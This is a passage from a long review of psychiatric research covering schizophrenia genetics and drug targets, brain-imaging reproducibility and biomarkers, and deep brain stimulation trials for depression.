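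Some genetic variants greatly raise the risk of schizophrenia, but they are rare. People with schizophrenia have fewer children on average, so natural selection tends to stop these variants from becoming common. Singh, Poterba and colleagues (2022), in *Rare coding variants in 10 genes confer substantial risk for schizophrenia*, looked for them in the protein-coding DNA of 24,248 patients and 97,322 other people, counting only variants that appeared five times or fewer in the whole sample. Variants this rare can't be tested individually, so they pooled the damaging variants in each gene and tested whether patients had more of them. Ten genes showed a significant excess in patients, with odds ratios from 3 to 50.

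One of the ten was GRIN2A, which encodes part of the NMDA receptor, the glutamate receptor that ketamine blocks. The table shows how different variants in or near this gene would change a lifetime risk of 1 percent.

| Genetic difference | Odds ratio | Resulting lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Common variant near GRIN2A | 1.057 | 1.06% |
| Rare, moderately damaging variants | 2.4 | 2.3% |
| Rare, severely damaging variants | 24 | 20% |

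The pattern is persuasive because risk rises with the amount of damage to the gene. But so few people have the severe variants that the true odds ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 221, which corresponds to a lifetime risk of 5 to 69 percent.

The list of rare-variant genes has also proved less stable than the list of common loci. In *Analysis of Rare Coding Variation Identifies New Genetic Contributors to Schizophrenia*, Sealock, Dowd and colleagues (2026) studied 87,959 patients and found 16 genes at the strict threshold. These include six of the original ten, but not GRIN2A or GRIA3, the two glutamate receptor genes from 2022. Both had passed the earlier threshold by only a factor of three or four, and results that narrowly pass a threshold are often partly due to luck. GRIN2A remains a reasonable candidate because the common variant near it provides separate support, but the estimate of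 24 is probably too high.

Other rare mutations delete or duplicate whole stretches of DNA. *Contribution of copy number variants to schizophrenia in East Asian populations* brings to 15 the number of these mutations known to raise the risk of schizophrenia. They are hard to use in drug design because one deletion can remove many genes. *Rare coding variation implicates thirteen genes in bipolar disorder* (Liao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers 64,435 patients. One of the thirteen genes, ATP9A, is also among the 16 that Sealock and colleagues linked to schizophrenia.

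### From a locus to a drug

To develop a drug from a locus, a company also needs to know which gene matters, in which cells, whether to increase or reduce the gene's activity, and when in a patient's life to do so.

It is hard to identify the responsible gene at each locus. Trubetskoy and colleagues narrowed their 287 loci to 120 likely genes. Kraft, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying drug targets for schizophrenia through gene prioritization*, applied different methods to the same core data and arrived at 101. Only 37 genes are on both lists. Kraft and colleagues have some reason to prefer their own. In tests on loci where the right gene is fairly clear, their main method picked it 79 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the method behind many of the 2022 choices. Their list also includes DRD2, the gene for the dopamine receptor that antipsychotics block, which is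 the best-established drug target in schizophrenia. DRD2 was not on the 2022 list, so other drug targets are probably missing from it too.

The evidence on cell types is clearer but less useful. The risk genes are especially active in neurons, both those that excite other cells and those that inhibit them, and Trubetskoy and colleagues found little sign of this in the brain's supporting cells. This strengthens the case that schizophrenia is a disorder of neurons. But the neurons are spread across the cortex, the hippocampus and several deeper regions, so the evidence doesn't identify which ones a drug should target.

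A drug that shifts a protein's level or activity in the wrong direction could make patients worse. Most common risk variants lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so they probably alter how much of a protein a cell makes, and it is often unclear whether the harm comes from too much or too little. One of the 120 genes, ACE, encodes an enzyme that a major class of blood pressure drugs blocks. The variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia seem to reduce this enzyme's activity, so reusing those drugs to treat schizophrenia would reduce it further.

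Rare mutations help show whether a drug should increase or block a protein. A mutation that cuts a protein short usually leaves the cell with less of it, so a drug should restore what is missing. However, chemists generally find it easier to block a protein than to restore one.

The hardest of these problems may be working out when the risk genes do their harm. Hall and Bray (2022), in *Schizophrenia Genomics*, ask whether the genes disturb synapses (the connections between neurons) while the brain is developing, disturb how synapses change in adults, or both. If most of the harm occurs during development, a drug given to adults may come years too late.

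### Complement gene C4

C4 belongs to the complement system, a part of the immune system that tags bacteria and debris for removal. In the developing brain, complement also tags synapses, and immune cells called microglia then remove them. Adolescents normally lose many synapses through this pruning.

The strongest signal in the 2014 study came from a region of chromosome 6 that contains many immune genes. Researchers traced part of the signal to the gene C4, which varies in structure and in the number of copies people carry. *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence* summarises the resulting theory that some versions of C4 increase the activity of the C4A form, and that higher activity is associated with higher risk, which may be due to abnormal synaptic pruning in adolescence. This account is unusually complete for a psychiatric gene because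 it suggests a mechanism, the age at which it acts, and the direction of its effect on risk.

Another gene on both lists of likely genes, CSMD1, gives the pruning hypothesis some support. CSMD1 normally restrains complement, so too little of it, like too much C4, would increase complement activity. Kraft and colleagues note that people in a first episode of psychosis have reduced CSMD1 activity, and that mice without the gene show behavior resembling the withdrawal seen in schizophrenia. But if faulty pruning were a main cause of schizophrenia, one might expect many risk genes to be most active in microglia, and Trubetskoy and colleagues found little evidence of that.

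The C4 theory has advanced a long way as an explanation, but it has not led to a treatment, and a treatment based on it would be difficult. If excessive pruning in adolescence does the damage, doctors would have to treat teenagers before they fell ill. Polygenic scores can't identify which teenagers need treatment, because even in the top 1 percent of scores, about 19 in 20 would take the drug unnecessarily. The drug would also weaken one of their defences against infection.

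### Glutamate receptor gene GRIN2A

GRIN2A has come closer to a treatment. It is fairly clear that a treatment should make NMDA receptors work better, because mutations that damage the gene raise the risk and drugs that block the receptors can cause psychosis. Chemists already had compounds that improve the receptors' function indirectly, by raising glycine levels.

Kraft and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 40 trials with 4,937 patients, in which adding drugs of this general kind improved the symptoms of schizophrenia more than placebo did. They also had hopes for iclepertin, but it failed in its three large trials. Those trials measured thinking and daily functioning rather than psychosis, so they don't directly contradict the pooled result. But they do show that a treatment can fail even when the gene is plausible, researchers know which way to change its activity, and the drug acts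 on its target as intended.

GRIN2A may still be a good clue. Severe mutations in the gene are so rare that nearly everyone in the iclepertin trials must have had working copies, and their illness may have had little to do with NMDA receptors. The gene is also most active in late childhood and adolescence, and Paul and Potter ask whether such drugs would have worked if patients had taken them before the illness was established. Nobody has tested that, and a trial would have the same problem as one for C4, because doctors don't know whom to treat.

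### The case for patience

Across medicine, genetic evidence does seem to help drug development. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimated that drug programmes with human genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. Kraft and colleagues report that 63 percent of the drugs the FDA approved from 2013 to 2022 had such support.

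The 63 percent figure doesn't show that genetics led anyone to those drugs, because researchers can find genetic support long after a drug is in use. Antipsychotics now have genetic support from the association near DRD2, but doctors were using chlorpromazine 60 years before anyone found that association. The ratio of 2.6 is better evidence because it compares programmes with and without genetic support.

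Genetic support for drug targets would not transform psychiatry by itself. Kraft and colleagues put the share of psychiatric drugs that get from phase 1 to approval at 6.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent across medicine. If the 2.6-fold increase associated with genetic support holds for psychiatric disorders, the psychiatric rate would rise to about 16 percent. Five in six drugs would still fail, but that would be a large improvement for companies that have been losing billions.

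By one estimate, companies have tested only 1.9 percent of the genetically supported targets for psychiatric disorders in clinical trials. Researchers found most of the loci in 2014 or later, and many in 2022 or later. Even the orexin sleeping pills took 16 years to develop, so by that standard it is too early to call psychiatric genetics a medical failure.

Some of the next tests could be cheap because the drugs already exist. Sixteen of Kraft and colleagues' 101 genes, including DRD2, encode targets of drugs that companies have sold or tested, and seven more look suitable for new drugs. Several of the 101 encode parts of calcium channels, which some blood pressure drugs block. In one trial, 11 of 13 people with bipolar disorder who had not responded to lithium improved on the calcium channel blocker verapamil, with or without lithium. A study of 10,460 patients linked a related group of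 calcium channel blockers to fewer psychiatric readmissions. Thirteen people are too few to prove that verapamil works, and patients who take blood pressure pills may differ in other ways from those who don't, but both results justify a proper trial.

Kraft and colleagues also suggest a way around psychiatry's poor animal models. Two of their genes, PDE4B and VRK2, lie in regions of the genome linked to addiction as well, and rats are much better models of addiction than of psychosis. Ibudilast, which blocks PDE4B and other enzymes, halved the amount of alcohol rats drank, and in a randomised trial it cut people's odds of heavy drinking by 45 percent. These results don't show whether it would help people with schizophrenia.

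### Too many causes to treat?

Paul and Potter doubt that waiting longer will be enough. They had expected genetics to reveal a few major risk genes, each leading to a disease process that a drug could correct. They see no such direct path from gene to drug in a highly polygenic disorder, which has very many small genetic causes. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have largely different sets of risk variants, so correcting any one variant might do little for either patient.

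Part of this worry comes from confusing a variant's effect with a drug's. The common variant near DRD2 barely changes anyone's risk, yet drugs that block the DRD2 receptor relieve psychosis in many patients. A variant might change a protein's activity by a few percent, while a drug can block it almost completely. Minikel and colleagues found that the advantage from genetic support hardly depended on how large the genetic effect was, which also suggests that a weak variant can point to a good target.

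But this defence doesn't help a company choose among a hundred genes. Doctors knew that blocking DRD2 worked before geneticists found the variant, and without that knowledge DRD2 would be one gene on a long list. Researchers hoped that many risk genes would converge on a few processes that one drug could correct. Some do converge on synapses, but only 15 of the 106 proteins on Trubetskoy and colleagues' list have known roles there, and those 15 have very different functions. The synapse is also far too broad a target, since the brain uses synapses for nearly everything it does.

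Genetic support hasn't kept particular drugs from failing either. GRM3, another of the 101 genes, encodes one of the receptors that the failed drug pomaglumetad activates. A drug aimed at the calcium channel encoded by a third gene, CACNA1I, also showed no benefit. But the established antipsychotic olanzapine did no better in the same trial, so the result is weak evidence about the target.

Hyman, who now directs a psychiatric genetics centre at the Broad Institute, made a stronger claim in the institute's interview *How to jump-start new psychiatric and neurological drug development* than he did elsewhere in 2023. He said genetics had given research on psychiatric disorders its "first durable insights into disease mechanisms". He was right that the insights are durable, at least for common variants. Association studies have produced a list of inherited causes that holds up when more patients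 join the study, which is what geneticists designed them to do. They did so before leading to any new psychiatric drug, and Hyman expected the first practical uses to be biomarkers rather than treatments.

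## Brain imaging and the search for diagnostic tests

Psychiatrists were waiting for biomarkers long before the large genetic studies, and brain scans looked like the most direct way to find them. David Kupfer led the team that wrote the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which American psychiatrists use to diagnose patients from their symptoms. When the new edition came out, Kupfer admitted in *Statement by David Kupfer, MD* (2013) that his profession had expected biological tests since the 1970s, had been telling patients for decades that the tests were coming, and was "still waiting" for them.

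### What a functional scan measures

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, not the electrical signals of nerve cells. When cells in part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there, and the scanner detects the slight magnetic difference between blood with more oxygen and blood with less. Nerve cells signal within milliseconds, but this blood response takes seconds, and Wang and colleagues note that the signal pools the activity of millions of cells. A bright patch on a scan shows that a region is more active, but not which cells are active or what they are doing.

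In some studies, volunteers perform a task in the scanner, such as the game played for money in the aticaprant trial. In others, they lie still while researchers measure functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different regions rises and falls together. Dividing the brain into 394 regions gives researchers 77,421 pairs to examine.

The typical psychiatric imaging study compares the average brain scan of a group of patients with that of healthy volunteers. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, so the groups have mostly been small. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) report in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* that the median imaging study had about 25 people. A sample of that size is enough to map the main features of brain organisation, which are much the same in everyone, but far too small to find subtle differences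 between individuals.

### Flexible analysis and small samples

Before a scan yields a result, researchers have to decide how much head movement to tolerate, how to clean up the signal, which regions to examine and which symptom scores to compare them with. Each choice may be reasonable, but a team that tries several versions of the analysis and reports only the one that shows an effect will often report noise. If a team runs 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one result that passes the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance.

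Pattern-finding software adds to the danger because it can fit the quirks of the people in a study. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) randomly shuffled people's scores so that the scans could not predict them. When they tested a model on the same people they had trained it on, its predictions still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the shuffled scores. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so this would have looked like an impressive discovery.

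Marek and colleagues examined how far sample size alone could explain the failures. They used three large collections of scans, from 11,874 American children aged nine and ten, 1,200 young adults, and 35,735 middle-aged and older British adults. For the main analysis, they kept only the 3,928 children who had stayed still enough for at least eight minutes. They compared 41 measures, including intelligence tests and a checklist of psychological problems, with the thickness of the brain's outer layer and the connections between brain regions.

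The typical correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1 percent exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a second group was 0.16, which explains less than 3 percent of the differences between people. Measures of mental health generally had weaker correlations than tests of thinking.

The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from the full group to see what separate teams would have found.

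| People in the sample | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 | Chance could shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction |
| Under 500 | About 5% of significant findings held up in a second sample of the same size |
| 1,000 | Half of significant findings were at least twice their true size |
| 1,964 | 25% of significant findings held up |
| 2,200 | 80% chance of detecting the strongest 1% of associations, using a lenient threshold |
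| 9,500 | The same chance, using a threshold strict enough for the number of comparisons |

Two honest teams that each studied 25 people could reach opposite conclusions about the same correlation. Stricter statistics don't help in studies this small, because only a greatly exaggerated correlation can pass a strict threshold. Journals prefer significant results, so the exaggerated correlations are also the most likely to be published. Psychiatric genetics had the same problem with candidate genes, and Marek and colleagues recommend the same remedy, which is to pool data from thousands of people.

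Their figures don't settle how well scans can detect an illness, because most of the children weren't psychiatric patients. Brain scans of people with schizophrenia may differ from those of healthy people more than schoolchildren's scans differ from one another.

### Can smaller studies work?

Spisak and colleagues argue that Marek's team made studies that combine many brain features look worse than necessary by testing some models on the same people used to train them. When Spisak's team trained models on some people and tested them on others, it needed only 75 to 500 people to get repeatable results for five of six traits. With the prediction method Marek's team had used, fewer than 500 people were enough for only three of the six. The traits were age and various thinking skills, not symptoms of mental illness, and the volunteers were young adults scanned on a single machine.

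Both teams agree that studies can be much smaller when they compare each person with themselves. Spisak and colleagues point to a model that detects physical pain from a brain scan. Researchers trained it on only 20 people, yet it worked in more than 600 people from 20 other studies, with a very large effect size of 2.3. Comparing scans of the same person in different states removes differences between people's brains that have nothing to do with pain.

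Giving people a task doesn't bring the same benefit if researchers still compare one person with another. Marek and colleagues compared 86 measures of brain activity during tasks with 39 measures of behaviour and found correlations about as weak as those from people at rest.

Other changes to a study's design can help. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) drew on 77,695 scans from 63 studies and found that following people over time can produce larger effects. Longer scans can partly make up for a smaller sample. In Marek's data, the reliability of connectivity measurements (how well repeated measurements of the same person agree) was 0.39 in the collection with six minutes of scanning per person and 0.79 in the one with an hour.

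These designs could use repeated scans to show how a drug changes a patient's brain, but they suit first diagnosis less well because the doctor has no scan of the patient from before the illness. The doctor has to compare the patient with other people, and that kind of comparison needs thousands of participants.

### From a group difference to an individual test

Even a difference between groups that appears in every study may be useless for diagnosis. Suppose patients' average on some brain measure is 0.3 standard deviations above that of healthy people. In a study with 1,000 people in each group, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a billion. But the two groups would overlap so much that the best cut-off would classify only about 56 percent of people correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Classifying 80 percent correctly would require averages about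 1.7 standard deviations apart.

Researchers have tried to do better by combining many measurements, and early results looked excellent. *Classification of Different Therapeutic Responses of Major Depressive Disorder*, published in 2012, reported 82 to 91 percent accuracy in telling depressed patients from healthy volunteers, but with only 17 or 18 people in each group. Stolicyn, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Automated classification of depression from structural brain measures*, noted that most studies reporting accuracy of 80 percent or more were fairly small and included no attempt to replicate the results in larger samples.

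*A systematic evaluation of machine learning–based biomarkers for major depressive disorder* (2024) tested whether programs could detect depression from several kinds of brain scan in 1,801 people. The best program was right 62 percent of the time, and the paper concluded that none of the markers could identify individual patients. This is stronger evidence against a scan for depression than Marek's correlations, because the study compared patients with healthy people and let the software combine any information that improved its predictions.

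Even a scan that reached 80 percent sensitivity and specificity would have limited use. It would correctly identify 80 percent of people who are ill (sensitivity) and 80 percent of people who are healthy (specificity). The table shows the results if doctors used it to scan 10,000 people.

| Share who are ill | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Share of positive results that are correct |
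|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a typical study | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 30%, as might happen in a clinic | 2,400 | 1,400 | 63% |
| 1%, as in screening for schizophrenia | 80 | 1,980 | About 4% |

The scan is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last one, there are so many healthy people that the fifth who wrongly test positive far outnumber the correct positive results. For half of the positive results to be correct when 1 percent of people are ill, the scan would need a specificity of about 99.2 percent. Studies with equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers therefore make a test look far more useful than it would be for screening.

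Doctors also need help telling one illness from another, whereas they rarely need a scan to tell a depressed patient from a healthy volunteer. Scans may be worse at separating illnesses because the illnesses overlap in the brain as well as in their symptoms. Wang and colleagues give the example of an overactive amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, which can accompany general anxiety, panic disorder or a specific phobia. *Breaking the norm*, a 2026 paper on brain structure in depression and anxiety, gives an overlap of up to 26 percent of cases, so a study that sorts people into one illness or the other starts with groups that aren't clearly distinct.

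### The Research Domain Criteria

NIMH introduced the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) around 2010, while Insel was director. The reasoning was that better scans wouldn't help if the diagnoses themselves were the problem. Researchers had been starting with a diagnosis such as depression and searching for its biology. Under RDoC, they would start with a function of the brain, such as responding to threats or rewards, and study how it varies among people, whatever their diagnosis. They could measure the function at several levels, from genes and circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports.

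RDoC's long-term aim was to base diagnosis on biology, but Cuthbert, who led the project, wrote that NIMH had not started it as a pilot for a new diagnostic system. He told Scientific American that he hoped the DSM would eventually include biological information, and that RDoC would not replace it, though people often describe the project as an attempt to do so.

RDoC has changed how some researchers choose whom to study. The fast-fail trial of aticaprant, for example, followed RDoC's approach. But RDoC has not given doctors another way to diagnose patients, and Khalsa, Barch and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* that most trials still use symptom checklists to recruit people.

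Sorting patients by brain function requires measuring it reliably in each patient. In the children Marek and colleagues studied, connectivity scans had a reliability of 0.48, much lower than the 0.94 for a supposedly more subjective checklist of psychological problems. A consistent questionnaire may still lump different illnesses together, but researchers can't replace it with a scan whose results vary noticeably from day to day.

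Aragona (2017), in *The Impact of Translational Neuroscience on Revisiting Psychiatric Diagnosis*, argues that a symptom depends partly on how a person interprets what is happening to them, which in turn depends on their history and culture. The same brain signal could therefore lead to different symptoms in different people. Aragona thinks researchers should still connect brain measurements with patients' experience, but shouldn't expect one to translate perfectly into the other. If that is right, doctors would still need to ask patients how they feel, even with very accurate scans.

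### Biomarkers in practice and in the next DSM

In 2026, doctors did not routinely use any imaging biomarker to diagnose psychiatric disorders. They scan some patients to rule out other causes of their symptoms, such as a brain tumour, but a normal scan doesn't show whether a patient has depression or schizophrenia.

The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM, has also found biomarkers inadequate. According to Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), its biomarker committee found that none, apart from those for Alzheimer's disease, had been accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. Cuthbert, who spent years promoting biological measurement, is one of the committee's two leaders, so he has accepted that the measurements aren't ready.

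The American Psychiatric Association nevertheless plans to make room for biological tests in its diagnostic manual, the DSM. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a manual in which doctors would record four kinds of information: the patient's circumstances and daily functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur in many disorders. The biological part would contain few validated tests at first. The committee's next job is to set criteria for listing candidates. The association wants to update the manual online as evidence arrives instead of waiting many years for a new edition. It also plans to change "Statistical" in the manual's title to "Scientific".

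In an example from the proposal, a patient has prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress and an alcohol problem, and the doctor records an overactive amygdala under biological factors. It isn't clear what the doctor should do with that information. Awais Aftab, the psychiatrist who described the plans for Psychiatric Times, argues that the manual needs to explain how each part of an assessment should affect treatment, something past editions have avoided doing.

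Expectations for diagnostic tests have exceeded the evidence before. In a 2013 online poll, 65 percent of respondents predicted that the next edition of the DSM would include laboratory tests for psychiatric disorders, according to Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), by a former member of the manual's planning committee. Its author now thinks a single biomarker for a disorder such as depression is unrealistic, because the diagnosis probably covers several illnesses that look alike.

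### Predicting who will respond to treatment

A test that showed which treatment would suit a patient could help without making a diagnosis. Its positive results would also be much more reliable than in screening. If half of patients respond to a drug and the test has 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, about four in five of the patients it picks out would respond. Doctors now usually have to try one drug after another, and each failed attempt can prolong severe depression or psychosis by weeks.

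Some of the best evidence concerns about a quarter of people with depression, whose fMRI scans show less activity than usual in regions that help control attention and thinking. According to the association's committee, these patients respond poorly to standard SSRIs but benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain.

In a similar effort, researchers studying psychosis combined brain scans, eye tracking, tests of thinking and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They found three subgroups that cut across the usual diagnoses. Patients with low background EEG activity may do better on clozapine, but nobody has yet confirmed this. The finding would be valuable if true, because doctors are reluctant to try clozapine early given its dangers.

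A team in Amsterdam found that blood flow in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, helped predict whether the SSRI sertraline would work for patients with depression. The team's program also used the severity of each patient's symptoms, according to Gesund.at's *Antidepressiva* (2024). A scan would have to improve on predictions from symptoms alone by enough to justify its cost.

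The committee also lists C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, as promising. It is raised in about 27 percent of depressed patients, and these patients seem to do better on certain other antidepressants than on SSRIs. But Khalsa and colleagues name C-reactive protein and the stress hormone cortisol among markers that looked promising at first and then failed to replicate in larger treatment trials. Since the two expert groups disagree about it, C-reactive protein isn't ready to guide prescriptions.

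Khalsa and colleagues are more hopeful about EEG. They say several studies have shown that it can help predict who will respond to a drug or to placebo, and that companies use it too little when designing trials. One author works at Alto Neuroscience, which has a commercial interest in this view because it uses EEG and other tests to match patients to drugs. The evidence that EEG can predict response to antipsychotics is still at an early stage. In *Predicting Antipsychotic Response* (2026), the psychiatrist Jose Rubio describes encouraging pilot data and a plan to test an EEG measure on people starting a new drug for acute psychosis.

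A marker can also predict recovery without helping to choose a treatment. Patients with an unusual scan might do badly on SSRIs because they are more ill and would do badly on any treatment. To rule this out, researchers need to randomly assign patients with and without the marker to one of two treatments, and see whether the better treatment depends on the marker. They then need to repeat the result in new patients, using a cut-off fixed beforehand.

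Few markers have passed such tests. Kuntz (2026) reports in *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials* that Khalsa's group now sees validation, more than discovery, as the main obstacle. The group recommends checking promising markers against large existing datasets before paying for new trials, and sharing failures as well as successes. It also says drug companies mistakenly think they need lengthy FDA approval before using a biomarker in a trial.

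## Circuit control in animals and brain stimulation in patients

Even a perfect brain scan can't show whether unusual activity causes an illness or results from it. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens. In mice they can do this to one type of cell at a time. Doctors can also change activity in a patient's brain, but much less precisely.

### Switching cells on and off

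Optogenetics relies on light-sensitive proteins, the best known of which comes from algae. Researchers put the gene for the protein into a harmless virus, along with a stretch of DNA that lets only one type of cell use the gene. They inject the virus into part of a mouse's brain and wait a few weeks for the cells to make the protein. Then they shine light into the area through an optical fibre. The protein opens a channel in the cell's membrane, charged particles flow in, and the cell fires within milliseconds. Other light-sensitive proteins silence cells.

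Chemogenetics replaces the light with a drug. The virus carries the gene for an altered receptor that responds to a drug with little other effect, but not to the brain's own chemicals. One injection of the drug raises or lowers the activity of the chosen cells for hours. The experimenter has less precise control over timing, but the animal doesn't need a fibre in its head.

Both methods can show cause and effect because the experimenter decides when to change the cells. Suppose mice become less fearful whenever the light comes on, but mice that lack the protein behave the same whether the light is on or off. Then the change in the cells must have reduced the fear.

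The result is less informative about illness. Wang and colleagues point out that experimenters usually make many cells fire together, whereas brain cells normally fire sparsely and at different times. An experiment may therefore show what a circuit can do when strongly stimulated, rather than what it does in a sick or healthy brain.

Wang and colleagues contrast the 14,000 papers on optogenetics with a handful of early therapies. For chemogenetics, they count more than 3,900 papers but no approved therapy and no active clinical trial. These rough counts make the gap look larger than it is, because they include every paper in a medical database that mentions the method, even studies of vision or movement, and most of the researchers never meant to put a virus into a patient's brain. But the therapy they give as an example treats the retina, so counting it makes psychiatry look closer to new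 treatments than it is.

The tools could still help patients indirectly, by showing chemists what a new drug should act on. Heifets and Malenka (2019), in *Disruptive Psychopharmacology*, recommend starting with a drug that already seems to work, such as ketamine or psilocybin. Researchers would find the circuits it changes in animals, see which genes are active in the key cells, and use those genes to design better drugs. The plan is sensible because it starts from a benefit seen in people, but Heifets and Malenka gave no example of a drug found this way. Malenka had received fees from a company called Circuit Therapeutics.

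### Why control in mice hasn't carried over

The simplest obstacle is that doctors' tools are far coarser. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the scalp stimulates the brain's surface with magnetic pulses.

| Method | Used in | What it acts on | Timing |
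|---|---|---|---|
| Optogenetics | Animals | One type of cell, within micrometres | Milliseconds |
| Chemogenetics | Animals | One type of cell | Hours |
| DBS | Patients | Every type of cell within millimetres of the electrode | Continuous or patterned pulses |
| TMS | Patients | Centimetres of the brain's surface | Seconds to minutes |

In addiction research, rodents seek rewards much less when researchers silence the dopamine cells in one small region of the midbrain. But according to Wang and colleagues, using DBS to influence the same circuit in patients has had inconsistent results and significant side effects. An electrode can't target the dopamine cells without also affecting their neighbours.

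Even with better electrodes, researchers would still be studying a mouse's behaviour rather than a human illness, as they were with the forced swim test. Silencing one pathway from the amygdala makes mice less afraid of a signal they have learned to associate with a shock, but this has not led to a reliable treatment for anxiety. The mouse's fear is normal because the signal did predict a shock, whereas a person with panic disorder may be terrified when nothing has happened. Other symptoms, such as guilt or a false belief about being watched, depend on language and have no clear equivalent in a mouse.

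When one pathway in the brain stops working, others may become more active and restore the behaviour. This is part of the reason some people regain movement after a stroke, but it could also undo a treatment. Wang and colleagues say that switching a circuit on or off typically brings only temporary benefits. That claim seems too strong, because DBS can control the tremor of Parkinson's disease for years.

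Finally, different faults can cause the same symptom. Compulsive behaviour may come from an overactive circuit between the front of the brain and the striatum, or from weak control by the prefrontal cortex, and a treatment for the first fault might do nothing for the second. Conversely, a single fault, such as an overactive amygdala, can accompany several anxiety disorders.

This problem may be less severe than it looks. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* presents evidence that depressed patients' brains deviate from the norm in different places, but those places connect to a common circuit. Patients improved more after TMS when the stimulated spot had a stronger negative connection to that circuit. If this is right, one target might suit many patients. But the correlation was moderate (−0.41) and was no longer statistically significant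 once the researchers adjusted for differences in treatment.

### Electrodes for depression

DBS came more from surgeons' work than from circuit research. According to *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression*, it developed from evidence that rapid electrical pulses in one part of the thalamus could relieve a tremor. The FDA approved DBS for tremor in 1997.

The use of deep brain stimulation in depression owes much more to brain imaging. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and colleagues found that area 25, a small region deep in the frontal lobes, was overactive in depressed patients and in healthy volunteers whom they had made sad (*Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*). Activity there also fell when antidepressants worked. Surgeons treating severe depression had already often destroyed tissue in the same area (*Opportunities and challenges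 for the use of deep brain stimulation*).

Mayberg's team reported on its first six patients in 2005, and four of them were much better after six months. In a larger group of 20, 55 percent were still responding at the last follow-up, up to six years after surgery. These results looked remarkable for patients who had been ill for years and had tried almost every treatment, but everyone involved knew the stimulation was on.

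The controlled trial, called BROADEN, was a severe disappointment. Surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 people who had not improved on at least four treatments (Holtzheimer et al., 2017, *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*). The researchers then switched on the stimulation in 60 of them, chosen at random, and left it off in the other 30. For six months, neither the patients nor the psychiatrists rating them knew whose stimulation was on.

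Twelve of the 60 patients with active stimulation (20 percent) and five of the 30 without it (17 percent) responded, meaning that their depression scores fell by at least 40 percent. The researchers had expected response rates of 40 percent with stimulation and 18.5 percent without it. They had planned to enrol 201 people, but the trial ended early after an interim analysis. With only 90 patients, the result is compatible with a response rate anywhere from 13 percentage points lower with stimulation to 20 points higher. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, though one as large as the researchers had hoped for is unlikely. The device or the surgery caused eight serious complications.

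*A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Dougherty, Rezai and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar result for another target, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum. This target came from clinical observation, after doctors saw the mood of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) improve during DBS. In an earlier open-label study, 53 percent of depressed patients had responded after a year. In the controlled trial, three of 15 patients responded after 16 weeks of stimulation, compared with two of 14 whose devices were off.

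Defenders of DBS argue that these trials were too short and their rules too rigid. In BROADEN, doctors couldn't change the settings after the first ten weeks. Many of its patients responded later, when everyone had stimulation, and people who have been depressed for years seldom recover on their own. This argument is reasonable for area 25 but weaker for Dougherty's target, where the response rate never rose above 27 percent in two years of open-label treatment.

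A Dutch trial reversed the order. Doctors first spent months adjusting each patient's stimulation, and 10 of 25 patients responded, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. In a blinded comparison afterwards, patients were much less depressed with the stimulation on than off. This is the best evidence that DBS can relieve depression in some people, although suddenly switching off the device after months of use might itself make patients worse.

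### Better targets and devices that respond to the brain

Mayberg's group later concluded that surgeons should stimulate a nearby crossing of several nerve tracts rather than area 25 itself. The crossing's position varies from person to person, so surgeons used scans to find it in each of 11 patients. Eight had responded after six months and nine after a year, but this study also had no control group. *Closing the Loop* cautions that nobody outside the original team had repeated the result, and that some of the benefit might come from the team's unusually attentive care.

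Other researchers are looking for signals that predict who will benefit. In *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report implanting electrodes near a region involved in fear in 26 people in Shanghai. Half responded and 35 percent recovered during open-label treatment. Among the 17 patients with usable recordings, those with weaker slow rhythms in that region before treatment tended to show more improvement three months later. These rhythms accounted for 55 percent of the variation in improvement on one depression scale. But the team had compared many signals with many outcomes and checked the finding in a second set of recordings from the same people, so the marker still needs testing in new patients.

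Closed-loop stimulation is a more ambitious approach in which the device records brain activity and delivers a pulse only when it detects a pattern associated with symptoms. This could reduce side effects, and researchers can fit both the pattern and the target to the individual. The evidence is still very limited. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* reviews the five psychiatric studies found in a search up to 2024, each of which had one to five patients.

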